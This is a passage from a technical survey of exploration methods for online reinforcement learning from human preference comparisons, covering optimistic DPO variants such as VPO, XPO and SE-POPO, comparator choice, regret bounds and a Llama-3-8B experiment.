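Comparisons measure only differences in reward, so the agent cannot give each policy a score of its own. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, test policies against one another instead. Let $\phi(\pi)$ be the average features of the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. In round $t$ the agent keeps the candidate set

$$\Pi_t = \Big\{\pi : \langle\hat\theta_t, \phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\rangle + \bar\rho_t\,\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } \pi'\Big\}.$$

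Here $\bar V_t$ is a design matrix built from the policies' average features rather than from single trajectories, and $\bar\rho_t$ is a confidence radius enlarged to allow for the difference. The agent drops a policy from the set when another policy beats it by more than the error bar. It then runs the two remaining policies whose difference is most uncertain, as measured by $\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$.

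With this rule, the agent finds option C in the earlier example, where a greedy learner never tries it. Suppose the agent has compared A with B 100 times, estimates that B is 0.5 better than A, and guesses that C is 1 worse than B. With one feature per option, $\lambda = 1$ and a radius of 1, the error bar is 0.10 for A against B and 1.23 for C against either. The estimated gap between A and B is larger than its error bar, so the agent drops A as a candidate. The gap between C and B is within its error bar, so the agent keeps C. It then compares B with C and discovers that C is better. Once C is the only candidate, the agent compares it with itself and has no further regret.

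The regret bound follows from three observations, all of which hold with high probability:

1. The true weights lie in the confidence set, so the best policy $\pi^*$ always stays a candidate.
2. Every candidate $\pi$ has passed the test against $\pi^*$. Its estimated shortfall is at most one error bar, so its true shortfall is at most $2\bar\rho_t\|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\pi)\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$.
3. The agent runs the most uncertain pair of candidates, so this shortfall is at most $2\bar\rho_t\|\phi(\pi_t)-\phi(\pi_t')\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$.

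The loss in each round is therefore at most a constant times the uncertainty of the pair the agent compares, as the elliptical potential lemma requires. Pacchiano and colleagues obtain regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, when the agent knows how the environment responds, the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward is linear with bounded weights and features. The bound does not depend on the number of states. The features may describe a whole trajectory, such as whether a robot ever fell over, in which case the best action can depend on everything earlier in the episode.

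If the agent must also learn the environment, it adds a second bonus for each state and action, which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is of order

$$\kappa d\sqrt T + H^2\sqrt{SAdT} + H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AdT}.$$

For 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, 10 features and $R = 1$, the first term is about $51\sqrt T$ and the other two add up to about $26{,}000\sqrt T$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, this bound drops below the trivial bound of $T$ only after about 700 million rounds.

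Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, replace the reward function with the probability that one trajectory beats another. They assume that this probability and the environment's transition probabilities belong to known function classes, and that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. Weaker policies may beat one another in a cycle. The agent fits a preference function to past comparisons by least squares and keeps every function that stays close to the fit on those pairs. The bonus for a pair of trajectories is the largest difference between any two kept functions on that pair. Uncertainty about the environment is usually measured through predictions of the next state's value. Without rewards the agent has no value function to predict, so it uses whichever one makes the predictions of the remaining environment models differ most. A policy is a candidate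 if its estimated chance of winning plus all bonuses is at least one half against every rival, and the agent runs the pair of candidates with the largest total bonus.

Let $D_p$ and $D_e$ be the eluder dimensions of the preference class and the environment class, and $N_p$ and $N_e$ the numbers of functions needed to approximate them. With high probability the regret, counted in lost winning probability, is of order

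$$\sqrt{D_e H T\log N_e} + \sqrt{D_p T\log N_p}$$

up to logarithmic factors. If both classes are linear, with $d_e$ and $d_p$ features, this becomes $d_e\sqrt{HT} + d_p\sqrt T$. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than the order of $d_e\sqrt T + d_p\sqrt T$, which leaves a gap of $\sqrt H$ in the first term.

For a Bradley–Terry rater, the regret bound depends on $\kappa$ through $D_p$, although $\kappa$ does not appear in it explicitly. The paper's bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of the ratio between the steepest and flattest slopes of the preference curve, which is $\kappa/4$. Taking the square root in the regret bound leaves a factor of $\kappa$, as in *Dueling RL*. Measuring regret in winning probability instead of reward also makes little difference when rewards are small. Pacchiano and colleagues show that if features and weights have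 length at most 1, regret in winning probability is between 0.13 and 0.5 times regret in reward.

### The search for the most uncertain pair

Chen and colleagues concede that their algorithm is computationally inefficient. In each round the agent must find the most uncertain pair of candidate policies, and it cannot use dynamic programming, the standard planning method, to do so. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and picks the best action in each state separately. This works when the objective is a sum of rewards over steps, because the best way to continue from a state then does not depend on what the policy does elsewhere. The uncertainty $\|\phi(\pi)-\phi(\pi')\|_{\bar V_t^{-1}}$ is a norm of a difference of averages, which cannot be split into a sum over steps.

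In a small example of this problem, a coin toss sends the agent to room 1 or room 2, where it turns left or right. Turning right adds 1 to a single feature and turning left subtracts 1. The agent compares its policy with one whose average feature is 0, and the design matrix is 1. A policy that turns the same way in both rooms has an uncertainty of 1, while one that turns right in one room and left in the other averages 0 and has no uncertainty. The best action in room 1 therefore depends on what the policy would do in room 2. The agent does not visit room 2 in that episode, so recording its full history would not help.

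An obvious repair is to add up a separate bonus for each step, but in the example all four policies then get a bonus of 1, so the bonus no longer separates the informative policies from the rest. Step bonuses may also never shrink, because comparisons of whole trajectories do not determine the reward of each step.

Trying every policy is infeasible even for small problems. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, deterministic policies, and the agent needs the best pair. Wu and Sun add that the agent must track which policies are still candidates, a set that can be exponentially large even with finitely many states. The RL oracle that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume does not solve the problem either, because it takes a reward function as input and no reward function has this norm as its value. Wu and Sun say it is unclear how to carry out the search,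 though they do not prove that an efficient method is impossible, and they draw a random reward function instead.

### Optimism as an extra term in the DPO loss

A language model can produce far too many responses to keep a list of candidates, and nobody knows how to compute reliable confidence sets for networks of that size. Work from 2024 therefore builds optimism into the reward fit. Instead of the reward function that best explains the answers, the agent picks

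$$\hat r_t = \arg\min_r\big\{\mathcal L_t(r) - \alpha J^*(r)\big\}, \qquad J^*(r) = \max_\pi J_\beta(\pi; r),$$

where $\mathcal L_t$ is the negative log-likelihood of the answers, $J_\beta(\pi; r)$ is the KL-penalised objective under reward $r$, and $\alpha > 0$ sets the strength of the optimism. Among reward functions that explain the answers about equally well, this rule favours the one under which the agent could do best. A false hope does not last, because each answer that contradicts it adds to $\mathcal L_t$.

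As it stands, the rule fails. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged but raises $J^*(r)$ without limit. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, remove this freedom by choosing a fixed calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ and considering only reward functions whose average under it is zero. Their method, VPO, then follows in three steps:

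1. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy $\pi_r$ for a reward $r$ satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z_r(x)$, and its objective value is $J^*(r) = \mathbb E_x[\beta\log Z_r(x)]$.
2. Averaging the first formula over responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$ makes its left side zero. This gives $J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\big]$, which no longer contains the sum over all responses.
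3. Substituting both formulas into the rule turns the likelihood into the DPO loss. The part with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the new term does not depend on $\pi$ and drops out.

What remains is the DPO loss, summed over the comparisons so far, with one extra term:

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + \alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The new term lowers the probability of responses that the calibration policy tends to produce, which raises the probability of others. Suppose the reference model produces responses A and B with probability 49.5% each and C with probability 1%. Raters have compared only A with B and found them equally good. Let $\beta = 0.1$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The raters' answers fit equally well whether C's reward is 1 higher than that of A and B, equal to it, or 1 lower, and $J^*$ is 0.53,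 0 and 0.009 respectively. Optimistic fitting selects the first case, which has the highest $J^*$. The resulting policy produces C more than 99% of the time, so the next comparisons are likely to include it.

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), by Xie and colleagues, uses the same objective as VPO, up to the scaling of $\alpha$. Its calibration policy is the reference model, and it approximates the average using responses the reference model produced in earlier rounds. In each round, XPO compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference model, whereas VPO draws both from the current policy. Xie and colleagues argue that drawing both from the current policy can stop the agent from exploring when $\beta$ is small, and lower bounds for VPO make this argument precise. SELM (Self-Exploring Language Models) also adds an optimistic term to DPO, and Cen and colleagues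 interpret it as VPO with a different calibration policy.

The methods differ more in their guarantees than in their objectives. SELM has no proven bound on the number of comparisons it needs. Cen and colleagues prove regret bounds for VPO with linear rewards and a single response per prompt, at the same rate as when the learner sees rewards. In May 2024, Xie and colleagues objected that the bound in the first version of the VPO paper depended exponentially on the KL penalty. Cen and colleagues revised the paper in February 2025.

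XPO's theorem covers any finite policy class $\Pi$ that contains the best policy for $J_\beta$. It assumes a Bradley–Terry rater, total rewards between 0 and $R$, and an environment without randomness after the prompt, as in text generation. No policy in the class may depart from the reference model by more than a factor of $e^{M/\beta}$ on any response, for some constant $M$. With probability $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\alpha$, the best of the policies found in $T$ rounds then falls short of the optimal $J_\beta$ by at most the order of

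$$(M+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

The coverability $C$ is the smallest number for which one fixed distribution gives every response at least $1/C$ of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. With two possible responses, $C$ is at most 2, so XPO avoids Online DPO's lower bound, which grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. If there are a million responses and the class contains a policy for each one that always produces it, $C$ is a million. XPO's bound is therefore useful only when the policies in the class resemble one another or spread their probability widely.

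The factor $e^{2R}$ grows faster than $\kappa$, which grows like $e^R$. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy scales with the square of this factor, $e^{4R}$, which is about 55 at $R = 1$ and nearly 500 million at $R = 5$. A better choice of comparator reduces the number needed.

The theorem also assumes that the agent finds the exact minimum of the objective. Unlike the search that XPO replaces, which nobody can carry out, developers can run XPO with a small change to existing DPO code because its objective is differentiable. But the optimistic term makes the objective non-convex, so training may not find the minimum. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks, which is also when exploration matters most.

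### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

The extra term in VPO and XPO does not measure how often the agent has compared similar responses. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a policy can therefore abandon a good kind of response after a few unlucky answers. Their method, DEPO, brings back the design matrix. It represents each response by the average of the language model's last-layer activations, projected to a lower dimension by a fixed random matrix. The difference between the two responses in a comparison is the feature vector $x_k$, and the bonus is the elliptical error bar $b_k = c_t\|x_k\|_{V_t^{-1}}$ with a scale factor $c_t$. Each round the agent maximises the DPO log-likelihood plus

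$$\alpha\sum_{k\le t}\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_k'|x_k^{\mathrm{p}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k'|x_k^{\mathrm{p}})} + b_k\right),$$

where $x_k^{\mathrm{p}}$ is the prompt and $y_k'$ comes from an older copy of the policy, which the agent refreshes at fixed intervals.

The bonus does not depend on $\pi$, so it works only by moving the argument along the logistic curve. If the policy has cut a response's probability until the first part equals $-3$, the curve's slope there is 0.045. A bonus of 2 moves the argument to $-1$, where the slope is 0.20, so the term raises the response's probability more than four times as strongly. For a response that the policy has not cut, the same bonus moves the argument from 0 to 2 and weakens the effect. DEPO therefore mainly raises the probability of responses that the policy has made less likely on little evidence.

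Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO needs less data than earlier methods across several benchmarks, and they prove a bound on regret in winning probability. The proof assumes linear rewards, a finite class of reward functions, and comparisons that measure every feature direction to some minimum degree in every round. The last assumption removes much of the exploration problem, because uncertainty then shrinks in all directions whatever the agent chooses. The practical version departs from the theory by setting the scale factor $c_t$ so that the median past comparison always has about the same bonus. A typical bonus therefore does not shrink as data accumulate.

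### Bonuses for reward and dynamics

A robot has to find out what its actions do as well as what the rater wants. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, train several neural networks for each of three tasks: predicting the reward, predicting the next state (the dynamics), and predicting the long-run value of an action. The spread among the networks for a task serves as the uncertainty $u$. At each step the agent imagines many action sequences of length $H$ and looks for those with the highest score

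$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\big(\hat r_h + \lambda_r u^r_h + \lambda_d u^d_h\big) + \gamma^H\big(\hat q_H + \lambda_q u^q_H\big),$$

where $\hat r$ and $\hat q$ are the average predictions of reward and long-run value, and the discount factor $\gamma < 1$ gives later steps less weight. The agent carries out the first action and plans again. It adjusts the three weights $\lambda$ during training.

Because the bonuses add up over steps, a standard planner can handle them. However, their sum doesn't exactly measure what a comparison would reveal, as in the example with two rooms. Part of this loss is avoidable because raters compare segments of trajectories, so the agent can learn about partial totals. To choose its questions, UBP2 ranks pairs of segments from all the agent's past behaviour and favours those with high predicted reward and high reward uncertainty. Once the agent has used up its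 budget of comparisons, it stops planning with bonuses and follows a learned policy.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They compared it with methods that do not learn the dynamics, including RUNE, which adds a bonus for reward uncertainty alone, and with a planner that learns the dynamics but has no bonuses. UBP2 succeeded earlier than both in most tasks. The comparison with the planner is a better test of optimism, because the methods without a learned model differ from UBP2 in many other ways. A program answered the queries using the true reward, so the tests do not show how well the bonuses work when people make errors in their answers. Their proof that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes assumes smooth rewards and dynamics and well-calibrated Gaussian-process models, but the experiments use neural networks.

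Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, study smooth rewards and dynamics without a finite list of features. A kernel, which measures how similar two state–action pairs are, takes the place of the features, and its eigenvalues fall like $j^{-p}$ for some $p > 1$. Smoother functions and fewer dimensions mean a larger $p$. For Bradley–Terry raters and bounded rewards, their algorithm has regret of order

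$$T^{\,1-\frac{(p-1)^2}{2p(p+1)}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial in $T$. It adds random noise to the estimates in place of a fixed bonus, because the agent does not yet know which trajectory will result when it chooses its actions. Pavlovic and colleagues describe it as the first efficient algorithm with sublinear regret for comparisons in this setting. The rate can be very slow. At $p = 3$ the regret grows like $T^{5/6}$, and halving the average loss per round takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times for a $\sqrt T$ bound. At $p = 1.5$ it takes about a billion times as many.

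## What to compare a new option with

Optimism helps the agent pick a new option to try, but every comparison also needs a second option, which determines how much the agent can learn from the answer. Suppose two responses are worth 8 and 10, and the agent wants to know which is better. If it compares each with a response worth 0, a Bradley–Terry rater prefers the one worth 8 in 99.966% of comparisons and the one worth 10 in 99.995%, a difference of about 0.03 percentage points. If the agent compares the two with each other, the better one wins 88% of the time.

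Three direct comparisons, decided by majority, identify the better response 96% of the time. Comparisons with the response worth 0 become equally reliable only after about 12,500 for each response, or 25,000 in total. The agent learns from them almost only when there is an upset, and the response worth 8 loses about once in 3,000 comparisons, the one worth 10 about once in 22,000. Measuring the size of the gap to within a standard error of 0.5 takes more answers still:

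| Second option | How often 8 beats it | How often 10 beats it | Comparisons needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 | 99.97% | 99.995% | 200,000 |
| Worth 5 | 95% | 99.3% | 1,400 |
| Worth 9 | 27% | 73% | 80 |
| The other response | 12% | 88% | 38 |

The agent should therefore compare a promising option with another of similar value. At the start it does not know which options those are, so it needs a rule for finding them as it learns.

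### Two rules that fail

VPO draws both options from its current policy, while XPO draws the second from the reference policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives a counterexample for each rule. Each counterexample has a Bradley–Terry rater, three options and no prompt, and the agent knows only that rewards lie between 0 and $R$.

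In the counterexample for VPO, option $a_0$ is worth 1 and options $a_1$ and $a_2$ are worth 0. The reference policy and the agent's initial policy pick each option with equal probability. VPO measures optimism relative to a fixed calibration policy, which here picks $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $p < 1/4$ each and $a_0$ otherwise. The failure then develops as follows:

1. The first pair does not contain $a_0$ with probability 4/9. The answer then concerns only the difference between $a_1$ and $a_2$.
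2. The optimistic fit can still choose any reward for $a_0$. Since the calibration policy picks $a_0$ more than half the time, a policy looks best relative to it if $a_0$ is worth 0 and the better of the other two is worth $R$.
3. The next policy therefore picks $a_0$ with probability at most $1/(2+e^{R/\beta})$. The next pair almost certainly misses $a_0$ as well, and the fit makes the same choice again.

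The agent is uncertain how $a_1$ and $a_2$ compare with $a_0$, but it keeps comparing them with each other. Proposition 1 shows that if $R/\beta \ge 3$, then however strong the optimism is, there is a probability of at least $4/(9e)$, or about 16%, that every policy from round 2 to round $\frac12 e^{R/\beta}$ falls short of the best $J_\beta$ by at least 1/2. For $R = 1$, this lasts about 11,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ and 240 million at $\beta = 0.05$.

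Proposition 1 shows that VPO can fail with a badly matched calibration policy, but not that it fails with every one. The condition $p < 1/4$ rules out calibrating with the uniform reference policy, for which $p$ would be 1/3. If VPO used that policy and the answers showed $a_1$ and $a_2$ to be equally good, the optimistic fit would favour the untried $a_0$ for any $R$ and $\beta$.

An obvious fix is to draw the second option from the calibration policy, so that the answers address the uncertainty that drives the optimism. XPO does this, using the reference policy both for calibration and to draw the second option. In the second counterexample, $a_0$ is worth 0, $a_1$ is worth $R$ and $a_2$ is worth $R-2$. The reference policy picks $a_1$ and $a_2$ each with a small probability $q$, and $a_0$ otherwise. With $R = 10$, these are the three responses from the opening example.

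The agent soon prefers $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $a_0$, but the reference policy keeps supplying $a_0$ as the second option, so both good options win nearly every time. As long as $a_0$ never beats either of them, the optimistic fit gives both the maximum reward $R$, and the policy picks them equally often. Proposition 2 assumes $\beta \le 1$ and $e^{-R/\beta} \le q \le 1/4$. Then, with probability at least 1/64, every policy from round 2 to round $\min\{1/q, \frac12 e^R\}$ falls short of the best $J_\beta$ by at least 0.01, again for any strength of optimism. For $R = 10$ and $q = 1/10{,}000$, this lasts until round 10,000. The bound of 0.01 is small because it has to hold for every allowed $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the actual shortfall is 0.93, because half of the agent's choices are worth 8 instead of 10.

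The failure lasts long only if the reward range is large and the reference policy rarely produces a good option. Whenever the reference policy supplies $a_1$ or $a_2$, the agent may get an informative comparison. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* proves that a fixed KL penalty can also make comparisons with the reference policy good enough for agents that use no optimism.

### Comparing successive policies

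Each rule would work in the other's counterexample. Draws from the calibration policy would bring in $a_0$ in the first, and two draws from the current policy would pair $a_1$ with $a_2$ half the time in the second. Li and Yan propose an algorithm that handles both. In round $t$ it draws one option from the previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$ and one from the current policy $\pi_t$, and then fits

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \arg\min_r\Big\{\mathcal L_t(r) - \alpha_t\Big(\max_\pi J_\beta(\pi;r) - \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_t}[r(a)]\Big)\Big\},$$

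where $\mathcal L_t$ now includes the answer from round $t$. The next policy is the best one for $\hat r_{t+1}$ under the KL penalty. The current policy has replaced the fixed calibration policy, so the agent is optimistic about how much it can improve on what it does now.

In the first counterexample, when a policy picks only $a_1$ and $a_2$, $a_0$ becomes the most promising improvement. The next policy favours $a_0$, and the agent compares it with $a_1$ or $a_2$, drawn from the previous policy. In the second counterexample, successive policies soon concentrate on $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the agent compares the two good options.

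The regret bound covers a bandit with $A$ options and no prompts. Without a KL penalty, regret in $J_\beta$ is of order

$$\big(A^{3/2}R^{3/2} + A^2R\big)\sqrt T$$

up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. The curvature constant $\kappa$ does not appear. With a penalty, the bound depends on how well the reference policy agrees with the rater. Suppose that whenever one option is better than another by at least $g$, the reference policy gives the better one at least $1/m$ of the other's probability. Regret is then at most

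$$\Big(e^g + m^\beta\,T^{\frac{\beta+1}{\beta+2}}\Big)$$

times a polynomial in $A$, $R$ and $\log T$. In the second counterexample one can take $g = 0$ and $m$ close to $1/q$. With $q = 1/10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor $m^\beta$ is only 2.5, and regret grows like $T^{0.52}$. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is 10,000, and regret grows like $T^{2/3}$.

The rate is slower than $\sqrt T$ for every positive $\beta$. Li and Yan conjecture that any algorithm that avoids an exponential factor must have a slower rate, but do not prove it. The polynomial in $A$ is a greater obstacle for language models, because the agent learns about each option separately and a model can produce far more responses than anyone could compare. Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts open.

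### Renewing the comparator in stages

SE-POPO, an algorithm for language models, holds the comparator fixed for many rounds and then replaces it with a better one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, also change what the agent is optimistic about. VPO and XPO reward a candidate for the value it promises. SE-POPO instead rewards it for the share of comparisons it promises to win against the comparator $\pi_{\mathrm{c}}$. In each round, the agent maximises the DPO log-likelihood plus

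$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm c}}\left[\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}\right)\right].$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that the policy's response beats the comparator's under the policy's implied reward. A constant added to all rewards cancels, so the method needs no calibration policy.

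Within one stage of $T$ rounds the comparator stays fixed. Let $d$ be the number of features and $N$ the number of candidate reward functions. Compared with always using the best policy, the agent loses a total winning probability of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log N} + \beta T C,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $C$ is the KL divergence of the reward-maximising policy from the reference policy. The bound has no factor of $\kappa$ because answers directly reveal winning probabilities, and the agent has not yet converted them into rewards.

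The conversion is where the exponential factor usually enters. Against a comparator worth 0, the response worth 8 wins almost as often as the one worth 10, so a tiny loss of winning probability can hide a loss of 2 in reward. Lemma 4.1 shows that this cannot happen against a good comparator. Let $y^*$ be the best response, $y$ the agent's response and $y'$ the comparator's. If $R \ge 1$ and $y$ is better than $y'$ by at most 1, then

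$$r(y^*) - r(y) \le 20R\,\big[P(y^*\succ y') - P(y\succ y')\big].$$

The proof distinguishes three cases:

- The best response wins more than 80% of the time. The agent's response wins at most 73%, since its advantage is at most 1. The winning probabilities differ by more than 1/20, so the right-hand side exceeds $R$, and the reward gap cannot be larger than $R$.
- The agent's response wins less than 45% of the time. The best response wins at least half, so the difference again exceeds 1/20.
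- In all other cases, both responses are between 0.5 worse and 1.5 better than the comparator's. The slope of the preference curve there is at least 0.149, so a gap in reward produces a proportional gap in winning probability.

The agent can improve a poor comparator step by step. At the start, the comparator is the reference policy, whose responses are at most $R$ worse than the best. If the agent's response after the first stage is still more than $R-1$ worse than the best, it is less than 1 better than the comparator's. The lemma then applies, and the response must lose at least $1/(20R)$ in winning probability. If the average loss in winning probability is only 0.0005 and $R = 10$, at most 10% of responses can be this far from the best. The new policy becomes the next comparator, and after about $R$ stages nearly all of its responses are within 1 of the best. In a final stage, the lemma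 bounds the loss in reward itself.

Theorem 4.5 puts the number of comparisons needed for suboptimality $\epsilon$ at the order of

$$\frac{dR^7\log N}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Errors from about $R$ stages, each multiplied by the lemma's factor of $R$, make the chance of a poor comparator response of order $R^2\sqrt{d\log N/T}$. A poor one can cost up to $R$ in reward, which gives a total of $R^3\sqrt{d\log N/T}$. Each stage therefore needs $R^6$ times $d\log N/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, and there are about $R$ stages.

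### When is $R^7$ an improvement?

A polynomial eventually falls below any exponential, but $R^7$ is larger than $e^R$ for every $R$ between about 1.2 and 21.5. Whether SE-POPO improves on an earlier bound depends on the exponent in that bound. The table leaves out constants and all other factors.

| $R$ | SE-POPO: $R^7$ | Schlaginhaufen and colleagues: about $e^R$ | Wang, Liu and Jin: about $e^{2R}$ | XPO: $e^{4R}$ |
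|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 7 | 55 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 78,000 | 150 | 22,000 | $5\times10^8$ |
| 10 | $10^7$ | 22,000 | $5\times10^8$ | $2\times10^{17}$ |
| 25 | $6\times10^9$ | $7\times10^{10}$ | $5\times10^{21}$ | $3\times10^{43}$ |

$R^7$ is smaller than XPO's factor at every $R$, and smaller than $e^{2R}$ once $R$ exceeds about 6.6. The bound by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues has a smaller factor than $R^7$ up to $R = 21.5$, but it assumes linear rewards and an RL oracle and grows with $d^3$. At $R = 21.5$, the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. Human raters make mistakes far more often, so a range this large suits an automatic judge of right and wrong answers better than a person. In the simpler bandit without prompts or a KL penalty, Li and Yan's regret bound implies that the number of comparisons needed grows only like $R^3$.

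The theorem also assumes that, for every candidate reward function, winning probabilities are linear in $d$ known features of a pair of responses. This differs from assuming linear rewards, and the logistic curve makes the two assumptions hard to satisfy together. Take a reward with one unknown weight and two pairs whose features differ by 1 and 2. Raising the weight from 0 to 1 lifts the winning probability from 50% to 73% for the first pair and from 50% to 88% for the second, gains of 23 and 38 points. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 15 and 10 points. The two probabilities do not change in proportion, so one linear parameter cannot describe both.

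Adding features can always restore linearity, in the extreme case by using one feature for every pair of responses, but $d$ is then enormous. Chen and colleagues extend the theorem to other classes by replacing $d$ with a coefficient related to the eluder dimension, but they do not bound this coefficient for Bradley–Terry raters with linear rewards. Known upper bounds on the eluder dimension of such classes contain $\kappa$, so the exponential factor may return through the coefficient that replaces $d$.

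The KL weight $\beta$ also has to be very small. The suboptimality bound contains a term of order $\beta R^3C$. If the reference policy produces the best response once in a million samples, $C$ is about 14. For $R = 10$ and a target suboptimality of 0.1, $\beta$ must then be around $10^{-5}$. The experiments use $\beta = 0.1$.

### SE-POPO on Llama-3-8B

Running the full method on a language model requires new samples from the policy during each optimisation step, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They keep only the part of the bonus that concerns the comparator's response,

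$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x,\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm c}}\left[\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'|x)}\right)\right],$$

and prove that this changes the bonus by at most $\beta/2$ times a KL divergence. Like XPO's extra term, it lowers the probability of responses that the comparator produces. The logistic function weakens the push once a response has become much less likely than under the reference policy.

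They trained a fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B for three rounds with DPO, XPO and SE-POPO. A separate reward model answered all the queries. AlpacaEval 2 is a public benchmark in which another language model judges responses. Its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method after three rounds | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Held-out prompts: wins against the starting model | Average length on AlpacaEval 2 |
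|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.4% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 73.0% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 40.1 | 73.3% | 2,358 |

The starting model scored 10.2 on AlpacaEval 2, so most of the gain comes from online training, which all three methods share. On held-out prompts scored by the training judge, SE-POPO beats XPO by 0.3 percentage points and DPO by 1. Chen and colleagues consider this the more realistic test, because a developer would normally train and evaluate with the same kind of rater. They call public benchmarks with a different judge uninformative about how well an algorithm works in practice, yet the methods differ most on those benchmarks. They also chose the bonus weights of XPO and SE-POPO by performance on AlpacaEval, so a lead on that benchmark is weaker evidence. On nine academic tests, the three methods score within 1.3 points of one another.

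The experiment gives little evidence about which comparator to choose, because Chen and colleagues ran DPO, XPO and SE-POPO with both responses drawn from the current policy. The three methods differ only in their bonus, and the bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO are switched off in the last round. The experiment therefore does not test the staged comparators or XPO's original rule of drawing the second response from the reference policy.

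In a separate experiment with plain DPO, Chen and colleagues varied the comparator. They drew either both responses from the latest policy, or one from the latest policy and one from the starting model. After three rounds, the policy trained with both responses from the latest policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the policy trained with one response from each.

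In the same table, the second version has the higher average reward, −0.02 against −2.63. This contradicts the accompanying text, which says that rewards hardly changed between rounds two and three when the second response came from the starting model. The two figures are probably swapped, since the main results list −0.02 for ordinary DPO, which draws both responses from the latest policy. If they are swapped back, the average reward rises in the last round by 3.3 when both responses come from the latest policy and by 1.5 when one comes from the starting model. This fits the theory that the agent stops learning from a comparator once it always loses, but the evidence comes from one model and depends on a probable correction to the table.

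### A greedy option and an optimistic comparator

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, make the second option the one that explores. Their September 2026 paper covers one-step problems with prompts, a Bradley–Terry rater and any class of bounded reward functions that contains the true one. The agent first picks the option $a$ with the highest estimated reward $\hat r(a)$. With linear rewards and an elliptical confidence set, its comparator is the option $b$ with the highest score

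$$\hat r(b) + 2\rho_t\,\|\phi(b)-\phi(a)\|_{V_t^{-1}},$$

which is the estimated reward plus twice the error bar of the pair.

Suppose $a$ has an estimated reward of 10, and three rivals have estimates of 9, 7 and 2 with error bars of 0.2, 2 and 3. Each rival's score is its estimate plus twice its error bar, which gives 9.4, 11 and 8, so the agent compares $a$ with the second rival. The third rival is the most uncertain but probably too poor to be a useful comparator. An option compared with itself has an error bar of 0, so $a$ scores 10. Once every rival scores below 10, the agent compares $a$ with itself.

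For general reward functions, the agent chooses $b$ together with a function $r$ from the confidence set to maximise $2r(b) - \hat r(b) - 2r(a)$. The proof relies on these coefficients. The agent could have chosen the best option and the true reward function, so that pair cannot give this expression a higher value than the pair it chose. Together with the greedy choice of $a$, this implies that the shortfalls of $a$ and $b$ from the best option sum to at most $e_1 + 2e_2$, where $e_1$ is the error of $\hat r$ in estimating the gap between $a$ and $b$, and $e_2$ is the error of the chosen $r$ for the same gap.

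If both errors are at most $u$, then $a$ and $b$ together fall short of the best option by at most $3u$, so the true gap between them is also at most $3u$. For small $u$, the preference curve is steep in this range and the answer is informative. The number of rounds with larger errors grows at most logarithmically with $T$. The argument holds only if both options are good, because if only $a$ were close to the best, a poor comparator could still leave a wide gap and an almost certain answer.

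For linear rewards with $R \ge 2$, the regret is of order

$$d\sqrt{RT} + d^2R^2\kappa^2$$

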